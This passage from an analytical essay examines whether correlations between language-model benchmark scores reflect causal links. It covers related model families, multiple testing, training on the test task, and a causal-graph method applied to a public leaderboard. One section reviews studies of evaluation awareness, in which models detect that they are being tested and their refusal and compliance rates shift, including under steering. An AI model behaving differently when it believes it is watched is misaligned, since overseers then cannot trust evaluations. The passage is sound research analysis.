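A researcher with 37 independent models would find this correlation of 0.44 significant at the 1% level and might report that the link "survives controlling for capability". Testing more models would shrink the standard error but leave the correlation at 0.44, making the wrong conclusion look more certain. Even controlling for a capability proxy with a reliability of 0.9 would leave a correlation of 0.21.

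If the proxy's reliability is known, dividing its correlations with the two scores by $\sqrt{0.7}$ recovers the original 0.9 and 0.8, and the partial correlation returns to zero. But nobody knows how reliably parameter count measures capability. A better control would combine several indicators, such as training compute and scores on unrelated benchmarks, and use their agreement to estimate how well each one measures capability. Safety training would need its own indicators, and developers publish much less about it.

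### Why 37 models are not 37 observations

The usual standard error of a correlation assumes that each model is an independent draw, but the 37 models come from seven families: Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen2, Qwen3 and Phi-4. Many are base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model. The Qwen3 entries are even more closely related, because Nayan and colleagues ran each model with its reasoning mode on and off and counted the two runs as separate models. The two detection scores in each pair differed by less than 0.015.

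Duplicates add little information. If a researcher entered every model in a table twice, the correlation would stay the same, but the usual formula would report a standard error about 30% smaller. Including related models also shrinks the reported standard error, but by a smaller amount that depends on how similar their scores are.

To see how much, take two scores that are unrelated to each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Models in the same family correlate $\rho_A$ on the first score and $\rho_B$ on the second, and models from different families are independent. The correlation across $n$ models is then approximately the average of the products $A_mB_m$, with variance

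$$\operatorname{var}(r)\approx\frac1{n^2}\sum_{m}\sum_{m'}E[A_mA_{m'}]\,E[B_mB_{m'}]$$

Each model paired with itself contributes 1 to the double sum. Each model paired with a relative contributes $\rho_A\rho_B$, and all other pairs contribute nothing. If every family has $k$ members, each model has $k-1$ relatives, so

$$\operatorname{var}(r)\approx\frac{1+(k-1)\rho_A\rho_B}{n},\qquad n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho_A\rho_B}$$

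The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent models that would give the same variance. With 37 models in seven families, the average family size $k$ is 5.3. If the within-family correlation is 0.7 for each score, dividing 37 by 1 + 4.3 × 0.49, or about 3.1, gives an effective sample size of about 12.

With 12 independent models, a correlation must be stronger than 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. The correlation of −0.79 would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.002, but the estimate would be much less precise. Its 95% interval would run from about −0.94 to −0.40, compared with −0.89 to −0.62 for 36 independent models.

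The families are also unequal in size, which lowers the effective number further because a large family contains many related pairs. Of the 36 models whose activations Nayan and colleagues examined, ten are Qwen3 and only two are Llama 3.1. With these family sizes, the effective number falls to about 10. If the correlation of 0.7 held among all models from the same developer, there would be only four groups, the effective number would be about 6, and −0.79 would just miss significance at the 5% level. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since it treats Qwen2 as being as similar to Qwen3 as two Qwen3 models are to each other.

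The correlation of −0.74 among instruction-tuned models has less support. If that group consists of the 24 entries listed as instruction-tuned, reasoning or Qwen3 models, ten of them are Qwen3. The effective sample size is then about 7, and a correlation has to exceed 0.75 in magnitude to be significant at that size.

The 0.7 is illustrative, and anyone with the per-model scores could estimate the real values. The adjustment also corrects only for random error. A confounder such as safety training could produce a correlation of −0.79 no matter how many unrelated families were included.

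### Fifteen tests and one significant result

If none of the measures were related and the tests of the 15 pairs were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{15}$, or 54%. One significant correlation out of 15 would therefore be unremarkable if its p-value were close to 0.05.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and remains valid when the tests are related. Here it requires a p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Nayan and colleagues corrected for multiple testing when they compared individual models' detection scores, but they mention no such correction for the 15 correlations. If the 36 models were independent, the correlation of −0.79 would pass easily, with a p-value of about one in a hundred million. It would still pass narrowly with 12 effective models, but not with 10, where the p-value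 is about 0.007. Multiple testing alone therefore does not threaten the result, but it could if the models are also closely related.

Nayan and colleagues call the other 14 correlations near zero and treat them as evidence that the measures capture different things. Ordinary detection and format-controlled detection correlated at −0.18 among 32 models. Even if the models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −0.50 to 0.18. With an effective sample size of 12, it would be about −0.68 to 0.44. So the two measures are not nearly interchangeable, but they could still be moderately related.

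Noise may also have weakened some of the correlations. For the measure based on internal activations, Nayan and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer of a model and reported the best result. The average over layers was usually close to chance, so the best of as many as 47 results may be partly luck. If one measure has a reliability of 0.5 and another of 0.8, the observed correlation is $\sqrt{0.5\times0.8}$, or 63%, of the true one.

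### Methods from linguistics and biology

Linguists have the same difficulty when they compare languages. Spanish and Portuguese share many features because both descend from Latin, so they do not provide two independent confirmations of a rule about language. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) calls this Galton's problem and illustrates it with an earlier claim that languages with more speakers have more distinct sounds. When 1,182 languages were treated as independent, the number of speakers and the number of distinct sounds correlated at 0.39 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.44).

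Jäger then allowed for family effects by splitting each value into a part shared by the whole family and a part specific to the language. For two scores of model $m$ in family $f$, the same split would be

$$A_m=\alpha_f+a_m,\qquad B_m=\beta_f+b_m$$

This gives one correlation between the family parts $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and another between the individual parts $a$ and $b$. For population and sounds, the family correlation was 0.58 and the individual correlation was −0.07. Larger families tended to have more sounds, but within a family, languages with more speakers did not. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably connected with geography and history, explains the original correlation.

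For language models, the individual parts would exclude anything a whole family shares, such as its pretraining data. They would still include the difference between base and instruction-tuned versions, so the analysis would also need a term for instruction tuning. Jäger had over a thousand languages, so he could treat a near-zero correlation within families as evidence against a direct link. With 37 models, the uncertainty in the within-family correlation would be close to ±0.4, so a result near zero would not settle whether a direct link exists.

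Clustered resampling changes the estimated uncertainty of the correlation but not the correlation itself. The researcher draws seven families at random with replacement, includes every model in each family drawn, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this many times. About a third of the resamples would leave out Qwen3, which would show whether the result depends on that family. With only seven families, though, the confidence intervals are inaccurate and usually too narrow.

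Treating all members of a family as equally related is also crude, since an 8-billion-parameter model is closer to its own instruction-tuned version than to a 1-billion-parameter sibling. Evolutionary biologists use a family tree instead, and Jäger does the same for languages. He assumes that a trait changes at random along the branches but tends to return to a typical value, so the expected correlation between two languages falls with the distance $t_{ij}$ between them on the tree, as $e^{-\lambda t_{ij}}$. With such distances for models, the effective sample size becomes

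$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n^2}{\sum_i\sum_j e^{-(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)\,t_{ij}}}$$

where $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ describe how quickly relatives diverge on each score. In Jäger's analysis, the correlation between changes in population and changes in the number of sounds was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. A different pair of features passed the same test. Languages that moved towards prefixes also tended to move towards prepositions, with a correlation of 0.35.

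A tree for language models can come from developers' documentation or from the models' outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a measure of genetic similarity for the second approach. They gave each model 128 short beginnings of texts on mathematics or code, sampled 32 continuations of each, and compared the first four characters. If $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the share of model 1's continuations of text $g$ that start with $a$, the similarity of two models is

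$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

and their distance is $-\log S$. For example, if one model always continues a text in the same way and another does so half the time and otherwise uses one alternative, their similarity on that text is 0.71 and their distance is 0.35.

Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the distances largely reproduced the known families. For five models descended from Mistral 7B, the mathematics texts gave the correct tree, while the code texts gave the right branches but misplaced the root. The distances also predicted benchmark scores in families that Yax and colleagues left out when fitting the prediction, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores. Models that produce similar text tend to have similar scores, even across families, so separating the 37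 models only by family name may still overstate their independence.

The distances reflect more than ancestry. OPT and Pythia came out close together, probably because their developers trained them on versions of the same web data. This helps when estimating an effective sample size, since shared data also makes scores similar. But if capable models write alike because they are capable, adjusting for the distances could remove part of the relation under study. A tree also cannot represent a model that combines several ancestors or learns from another family's outputs. Jäger notes a similar limitation for languages that borrow from their neighbours.

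### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The format-controlled detection score did not correlate significantly with how steady models were under different framings, as it should have if recognising a test made them steadier. Benchmarks have a typical layout, which a model can learn to spot without recognising the purpose. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that classifiers trained on internal activations respond overwhelmingly to benchmark formatting. When Nayan and colleagues used her dataset, which separates format from purpose, the score of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. The −0.79 correlation may therefore reflect a link between resistance to framing and familiarity with benchmark formats.

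Nayan and colleagues also added a vector to the activations of one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while it was answering. Pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing them towards "deployment" made the model safer. This is evidence that the representation can influence behaviour, but the effect is the opposite of the usual worry that models behave better when they detect a test. The experiment did not measure whether the model's sensitivity to framing changed, so it does not test the −0.79 figure.

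They say that random vectors reproduced none of the effects, but their detailed results for detection are less clear. Pushing towards "deployment" lowered the model's detection score from 0.676 to 0.601, and a random vector of the same strength lowered it to 0.608. In the other direction, only the real vector had a large effect.

The direction of the effect on behaviour may also differ between models. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem steered several reasoning models towards or away from test awareness and found that compliance with harmful requests rose in some cases and fell in others. The average effect across such models could be near zero even if awareness strongly affected each one.

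The kind of awareness a researcher measures also matters. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the internal signal with what six models wrote about being tested. The correlation across prompts never exceeded 0.19 in any layer of any model. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, which limits how strong the correlation could be. But steering the internal signal made several models mention tests more often, so the weak correlation does not mean the signal has no influence.

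Whether a model refuses a harmful request may depend more on what it thinks is being tested than on whether it mentions a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they produced the most remarks about testing. The model refused in 34.7% of runs with no such remark, 42.6% of runs where it thought the user was testing its capabilities, and 79.8% of runs where it thought the user was testing its safety. Part of the difference comes from the requests, because some prompt both refusals and remarks about safety tests. When each request counts equally, the gap in refusal rates between runs with safety remarks and runs with no remarks falls from 45 to 35 percentage points.

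Zhuang and Aranguri then inserted sentences about either safety tests or capability tests into the model's reasoning, and the largest difference they highlight was 21.9 points. They describe the direction of the effect inconsistently. In the results section, they write that sentences about safety tests increased compliance, but in the discussion they write that sentences about capability tests led to fewer refusals. The inserted sentences probably did change behaviour, but the experiment cannot confirm the pattern in the unaltered runs until they resolve this contradiction.

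## Training for the test as a hidden common cause

Familiarity with benchmark formats can raise capability scores too. Developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge a model, and many choose their training data accordingly. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this training on the test task and found that it accounts for most of the lead that newer models have over older ones on MMLU and GSM8K.

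### Preparation without leaked questions

Leakage means that test questions end up in the training data, so a model can answer them from memory. Everyone agrees that this is a fault, and careful developers check for it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Comparing meaning is useful because, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, a paraphrased test question can get past a search for matching text.

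Training on the test task requires no test questions, so a search for leaked questions would not detect it. If a developer adds thousands of four-option questions from outside MMLU to the training data, the model gets better at choosing a letter, and its MMLU score rises. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures partly by testing them on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

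### The causal graph

Let $N$ record whether a model is from after November 2023, when technical reports began to mention these practices. $C$ is training compute, $T$ is the amount of preparation for the test, and $A$ is the score. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume these arrows:

$$N\to C,\qquad N\to T,\qquad C\to T,\qquad N\to A,\qquad C\to A,\qquad T\to A$$

Release date is a proxy for the choices developers were making at the time. Compute can affect preparation because a larger training set may contain more text that resembles the test. People outside the company usually cannot observe $T$, because developers rarely publish their training data.

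With two benchmarks, a developer's decision $D$ to prepare for tests becomes a common cause of both scores:

$$A\leftarrow T_A\leftarrow D\to T_B\to B$$

If some developers prepare their models for both a knowledge test and a mathematics test, the scores can correlate even among models with equal compute. A researcher who has controlled for compute might then mistake the correlation for evidence that knowledge helps with mathematics.

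### Fine-tuning every model on the same data

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They estimated each model's compute as six times its parameter count times the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and fitted

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\epsilon$$

where $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing and $c_e$ is the level of log compute below which models do no better than that. The coefficient $\theta$ is the average lead of newer models over older ones at equal compute. The standard errors allow for models in the same family being related.

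They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, tested it again and refitted the equation. For MMLU, the data were about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics examples. The table gives the size of each gap in percentage points, including two further experiments:

| Comparison | Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
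|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, questions rewritten as multiple choice | ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps after fine-tuning was statistically significant.

In causal terms, fine-tuning is the intervention $do(T=t)$. It gives every model the same $T$ only if preparation saturates, meaning that beyond some point more practice adds nothing, so that models with a head start lose their advantage. Leaving out the terms for compute and noise, the model is

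$$T=\phi N,\qquad A=\psi N+\gamma T$$

The original gap is $\psi+\gamma\phi$, and only the direct effect $\psi$ remains after fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated the part due to preparation, $\gamma\phi$, at 7.1 points for MMLU and 16.8 for GSM8K. They estimated the direct effects at −0.4 and 0.0 points, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2. On GSM8K, the newer models could therefore still lead by about 6 points for other reasons.

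The experiment on older models supports the method because the researchers knew which models had received extra preparation. They fine-tuned copies of the older models for one pass through the data, which gave the copies a slightly larger lead over the originals than the one observed naturally. Extra preparation can therefore produce a gap of the observed size. The researchers then applied the correction by fine-tuning both groups, which removed the lead.

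The rewritten questions are the best evidence against leakage. ARC consists of grade-school questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense. In the usual version of both, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer and older models scored almost the same in that version, with gaps of 0.1 and 1.2 points. When the same questions listed the options for the model to choose from, as MMLU does, the gaps grew to over 11 points. A model that had memorised the answers should have done well in both versions. Conversely, when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared, because most of it came from skill at multiple-choice questions.

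The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach a model both mathematics and the style of the test. If the newer models had learned more mathematics from similar data, their lead was a real difference in ability, and the correction removed it along with any effect of superficial preparation.

The fine-tuning also differed slightly between models. Accuracy fell for several of the newer models at the standard learning rate (which sets how much each training step changes a model), so the researchers used a rate ten times lower for those. This difference does not seem to have caused the result. When they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models unchanged, the gap on MMLU moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

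### The same problem on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2

Hugging Face replaced the benchmarks on its leaderboard partly because it suspected developers had trained models on them or on very similar data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested their 56 models on five of the six new benchmarks. They left out IFEval because base models aren't trained to follow instructions. Newer models scored higher than older ones at equal compute on all five.

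After fine-tuning, the gap disappeared on GPQA and MuSR, two benchmarks that Hugging Face had considered free of contamination. It fell by 40% on BBH and was no longer statistically significant. It fell by 33% on MATH and 19% on MMLU-Pro, and remained significant on both. The newer models may know more, and the fine-tuning data may also have been too different from these two tests. For example, MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining gap shrank from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

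Training for the test has therefore probably contributed to the positive correlations across the leaderboard, although nobody has measured by how much. Ruan and colleagues describe some model families as getting more out of the same compute, and training for the test may explain part of that difference too. Qwen 1.5 looked much better than Llama 2 and Pythia before the correction, but all three followed similar trends after it.

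### Apparent emergence

On MMLU, small models score close to chance, and accuracy starts to rise only above a certain amount of training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models at several points during fine-tuning to see how this threshold changed. Before fine-tuning, it was $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, it had fallen to $5.6\times10^{20}$, roughly the compute used to train Pythia 410M. A straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variance in accuracy before fine-tuning and 95% after.

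Many small models could evidently score higher on MMLU once they had practised the format. If models are all guessing, their MMLU scores differ only by luck and can't correlate with anything, even if the models differ in knowledge.

### Correlations that unequal preparation hides

Preparation can also hide a correlation between abilities when scores are above the guessing level. If preparation is unrelated to ability, the formula for two graders with related tastes, $r=(c+kv)/(1+v)$, applies here. $c$ is the correlation between the two abilities, $k$ is the correlation between the amounts of preparation for the two tests, and $v$ is the variance of preparation relative to that of ability. With $v=1$, if the abilities are unrelated but developers tend to prepare for both tests or neither ($k=0.8$), the scores correlate at 0.40. With the same $v$, if the abilities correlate at 0.9 but developers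 prepare for each test independently ($k=0$), the scores correlate at only 0.45. Preparation pulls the observed correlation towards $k$, which can be above or below $c$.

The follow-up study, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), mostly found correlations that had been hidden. The researchers took 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned each one separately on the training questions of each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

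The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks:

| Pair of benchmarks | τ as released | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open (factual questions) and WiC (meanings of a word in context) | −0.11 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K and MathQA (both mathematics) | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| CommonsenseQA and Social-IQA (both common sense) | 0.72 | 0.59 |

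Anyone looking at the released models would have concluded that NQ-Open and WiC measure unrelated abilities. The last pair is one of the two whose agreement fell, as expected if shared preparation had inflated the original figure. But with 276 pairs, one or two might fall by chance.

The score matrix also became simpler. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and the second's fell from 13% to 7%. Effective dimensionality, calculated from the published shares, fell from about 2.0 to 1.3. Zhang and colleagues call the corrected matrix "essentially rank one", meaning that one number per model is almost enough to reproduce all its scores. They suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark data, which other researchers have interpreted as separate abilities such as reasoning and coding, may reflect differences in preparation.

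That single number largely reflects scale. The largest model in the study has about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, and the first component rises with training compute. Among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average τ was 0.19 before fine-tuning and only 0.28 after it. Among those below 1 billion, it rose from 0.38 to 0.65. Equal fine-tuning removes one common cause but leaves another, model size, so the higher correlations are not evidence that one ability depends on another.

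Fine-tuning itself could also explain why the rankings agree. To check this, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models, before any fine-tuning, by how well they predicted newly published text. This ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. The corrected rankings therefore reflect something the models had before fine-tuning, though much of it could again be size, since larger models generally predict text better.

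Zhang and colleagues excluded five benchmarks on which more than 20% of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, which may have made the method look more effective. They also excluded one benchmark whose original ranking disagreed with almost all the others. This probably made the method look less effective, because it raised agreement before the correction.

### Potential and behaviour as released

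Equal fine-tuning measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, the score it can reach after that training. This helps someone choosing a model to adapt, but anyone who will use the model unchanged needs the original score. Zhang and colleagues present their method as a complement to ordinary testing.

The result also depends on the practice data. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, illustrates why. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an improvement may show only that the agent reuses a template. If the training tasks are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement is not evidence about the agent's ability to learn.

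For safety behaviours, it is often unclear what equal preparation would mean. Suppose a researcher suspects that developers' safety training explains why some behaviours occur together, and fine-tunes every model on the same examples of refusing harmful requests. The models may then refuse at similar rates, but the developers' own training is a large part of what a refusal test is supposed to measure. The new scores would instead show how readily each model learns to refuse. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) considers whether an evaluation reasonably represents deployment, and a model given extra training for the test may no longer represent the deployed model.

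Fine-tuning only for the capability test doesn't avoid the problem. A researcher studying whether mathematical ability is related to flattery might fine-tune a model on 600,000 mathematics examples, but this could also change how the model talks to users. Flattery measured in the fine-tuned copy would then describe a model that nobody uses. If the researcher measured flattery in the original instead, they would be pairing it with the mathematical ability of a different model. The resulting correlation might still be a useful predictor, but it would not show how the two properties are related in the released model.

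Potential is the right measure for some safety questions. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so its dangerous-knowledge score after fine-tuning may be a better guide to misuse than its score at release.

Closed models are a more practical obstacle, because the evaluator needs either the weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer, and some companies do not readily offer such a service. Many newer benchmarks also lack training questions. Even with open weights, the method takes a lot of computing. In the study of 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 H100 GPU-hours, compared with about 400 for the evaluations.

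Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is a weaker substitute for fine-tuning, but it also works with closed models. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model five examples instead of fine-tuning it, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a bit more than a third of the improvement from fine-tuning. The examples don't change the weights, but they could still influence how the model behaves in that conversation, so a safety test would have to compare its behaviour with and without them.

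## A causal graph of capabilities from a public leaderboard

To avoid retraining models, Jin and colleagues looked for causal structure in existing scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard v2. They treated the six benchmark scores as the product of three latent capabilities and inferred the causal links between those capabilities, which ordinary factor models leave out. In their graph, general problem-solving affects instruction-following, and both affect mathematics. The abstract describes this order as "a clear causal direction". If the graph is right, a developer could raise a model's mathematics score by training it to follow instructions. Jin and colleagues tried this on four models, so their graph can be compared with an experiment.

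### Why the base model has to be held fixed

Models fine-tuned from a stronger base model tend to score higher on all six benchmarks, so the base model is a common cause of the scores. The base model also affects how much a model gains from fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues therefore compare only models that share a base model. This removes differences in size, pretraining data and pretraining compute, including any that nobody recorded. The models can still differ in their fine-tuning. For example, a developer who trains on a mixture of instructions and mathematics problems may raise both the instruction-following and mathematics scores, even if neither ability helps the other.

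Jin and colleagues tested whether base models differ in more than their average scores by running a separate principal component analysis on the descendants of each of the eight most common base models. In each case, three components captured at least 90% of the variance. Those components define a three-dimensional subspace of the six-dimensional space of scores. They measured the distance between these subspaces on a scale where 0 means identical.

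Five base models had nearly the same subspace: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. No two of them were more than 0.03 apart. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were only 0.05 apart, but between 0.23 and 0.36 from those five. Qwen2.5-0.5B was at least 0.28 from every other model, including the larger Qwen2.5 models.

These differences affect predictions. Jin and colleagues hid some scores of models descended from Qwen2.5-14B, then estimated them both from the whole leaderboard and from the 332 Qwen2.5-14B descendants alone. In one set of tests, half the models had scores on only three of the six benchmarks, the same three for each model. Using the smaller, more uniform group gave a lower average error for 19 of the 20 possible sets of three. When the three were IFEval, BBH and GPQA, the average error was 12.4 points using the whole leaderboard and 7.0 using the descendants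 alone.

The subspaces also determine which base models the causal analysis can include. If capabilities translate into scores in the same way for every base model's descendants, the scores must vary within the same subspace. The three outlying base models don't meet this condition, so Jin and colleagues left them out. The five that do could still have different causal structures, because many graphs can produce scores in the same subspace.

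### The causal model

For a model descended from base model $k$, let $x$ hold its six scores and $z$ its three capabilities. The assumed model is

$$z=A_kz+D_k\varepsilon,\qquad x=Gz$$

$A_k$ contains the weights of the arrows between capabilities. The three independent sources in $\varepsilon$ stand for whatever fine-tuning did to the model. Each has variance 1 and acts directly on only one capability. The diagonal matrix $D_k$ sets the size of those effects. $G$ converts capabilities into benchmark scores and is the same for every base model, while the arrow weights and the sources can differ.

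The graph has no loops, so one can number the capabilities such that arrows run only from lower numbers to higher ones. Let $H$ be the matrix that recovers the capabilities from the scores, $z=Hx$. The sources are then

$$\varepsilon=M_kx,\qquad M_k=B_kH,\qquad B_k=D_k^{-1}(I-A_k)$$

$B_k$ is lower triangular, meaning that every entry above its diagonal is zero. The first source therefore depends only on the first capability, the second source on the first two, and the third on all three. Jin and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Component Analysis, estimates each $M_k$ from the scores and then searches for a single $H$ and a set of lower triangular matrices $B_k$ that reproduce every $M_k$.

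### How the method finds an order

Independent component analysis (ICA) provides each $M_k$. Like principal component analysis, it rewrites the scores as weighted sums, but the sums are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

This works only if the sources are not normally distributed. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because the difference must be zero whenever the sum is not. ICA can therefore distinguish the original tosses from their sum and difference. If $A$ and $B$ were instead independent normal variables with equal variance, their sum and difference would also be independent, and ICA could not tell which pair was the original. Even when the sources are not normal, ICA does not determine their order, so the rows of each $M_k$ are in an unknown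 order.

The next step uses differences between base models to find the order. Consider two benchmarks that each measure one capability directly, and suppose that the first capability affects the second with a weight of 0.5 in one family of models and 0.2 in another. The two matrices are

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In the correct order, the first rows of $M_1$ and $M_2$ point in the same direction. Once that direction is removed from the second rows, the remainders also share one direction, (0, 1). In the reverse order, the first rows would be (−0.5, 1) and (−0.2, 1), which are not parallel, so that order fails. If the weight had been 0.5 in both families, both orders would have passed. The method can find an arrow's direction only because the arrow's weight varies between base models.

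With three capabilities, the procedure subtracts from row $i$ of each $M_k$ its projection onto the span of the earlier rows, then stacks the remainders from all the base models into a matrix. If the order is correct, the remainders are all parallel, so the matrix has rank one. The direction that fits them best becomes row $i$ of $H$. For each candidate order, the procedure also finds the triangular matrices $B_k$ that bring $B_kH$ closest to $M_k$.

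Three rows have six possible orders for each base model, so four base models give $6^4$, or 1,296, combinations. The method tries them all and keeps the one with the lowest inexactness score. To calculate this score, it writes each source of the fitted causal model as a weighted sum of the independent sources from ICA. Let $\tilde J_{ij}$ be the weight of independent source $j$ in fitted source $i$, scaled so that the squared weights for each fitted source add up to 1. For one base model, the inexactness is

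$$\delta_k=\frac13\sum_{i\neq j}\tilde J_{ij}^{\,2}$$

This is the average share of a fitted source's variance that comes from the wrong independent sources. A perfect causal model scores 0. Jin and colleagues report the largest $\delta_k$ among the base models.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Jin and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct order when certain conditions hold exactly. These include having at least as many base models as capabilities, arrow weights that vary enough between base models, and sources that are non-normal and differ in distribution. The proof also assumes that ICA's results are exact, which would require a very large number of independent models, but many of the real models are closely related.

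Two of the assumptions are doubtful for capabilities. A graph without loops cannot represent abilities that strengthen each other. Assuming independent sources also rules out the mixed fine-tuning recipe, which affects both instruction-following and mathematics. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the first two capabilities might be correlated without either affecting the other.

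Even if all the assumptions hold, the capabilities remain partly undetermined. Jin and colleagues point out that, for any invertible lower triangular matrix $L$, replacing $H$ by $L^{-1}H$ and each $B_k$ by $B_kL$ leaves every $M_k$ unchanged. Each capability can therefore include any amount of the capabilities before it.

This freedom also affects the arrow weights. In the two-benchmark example, redefining the second capability as its old value plus $c$ times the first changes the weights to $0.5+c$ and $0.2+c$, and the data fit exactly as well as before. With $c=-0.35$, the weights are 0.15 and −0.15, so the first capability seems to help the second in one family and harm it in the other. The data determine only the difference between the two weights, 0.3. To fix the weights, a researcher has to decide what the second capability is, for example by defining it as the second benchmark score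 alone.

Other methods of this kind have the same limit. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, a 2025 paper that recovers the background, condition and ending of machine-written stories, identifies features and graphs only up to an equivalence class. The researchers could match the recovered features to these three parts because they knew what they were looking for, but nobody has a comparable list of a language model's capabilities.

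Jin and colleagues used regression to choose among the equivalents. They matched each factor to the benchmark that explained it best once the earlier factors were in the regression, then subtracted the earlier factors' contribution. This made the first factor resemble BBH, the second IFEval and the third MATH, and they named the factors accordingly.

The method also does not test whether each arrow exists. It finds an order and fits a weight for every arrow the order allows. Jin and colleagues say a further step could check the arrows one by one, but they left it out because the model is only approximate.

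### The published graph

The lowest inexactness was 0.04, which Jin and colleagues reached after dropping Qwen2-7B from the five base models. They take this as a sign that Qwen2-7B follows a different causal pattern. These are the weights for the remaining four:

| Base model | General to instruction-following | General to mathematics | Instruction-following to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.76 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
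| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.52 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.00 | −0.20 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.70 | −0.22 | 0.54 |

The inexactness of 0.04 is the best result from 1,296 combinations of orders and a search over sets of base models, so it may be small partly because the search tried so many options. Jin and colleagues do not say how low the score would fall if the data had no causal order, which they could find out by running the same search on simulated scores. They also report no score for the best order that puts mathematics before instruction-following, so it is hard to say how strongly the data favour the published direction.

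The remaining error is also largest between the two factors that matter most, instruction-following and mathematics. Their fitted sources should be independent, but the published covariances imply that they correlate at 0.39 for Llama-3-8B, 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 for Qwen2.5-14B. In the two Llama models, something other than the arrow therefore links the two factors, possibly fine-tuning on mixed data.

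The evidence for the arrow's direction comes mostly from comparing Llama models with Qwen models, because the weights from instruction-following to mathematics are nearly the same in the two Llama models and nearly the same in the two Qwen models. People may also fine-tune Qwen and Llama models for different purposes. Jin and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that their estimate of the average effect of fine-tuning would be misleading if developers tended to choose Qwen for mathematics. The same habit could distort the graph if it changed how much mathematics data came with the instruction data.

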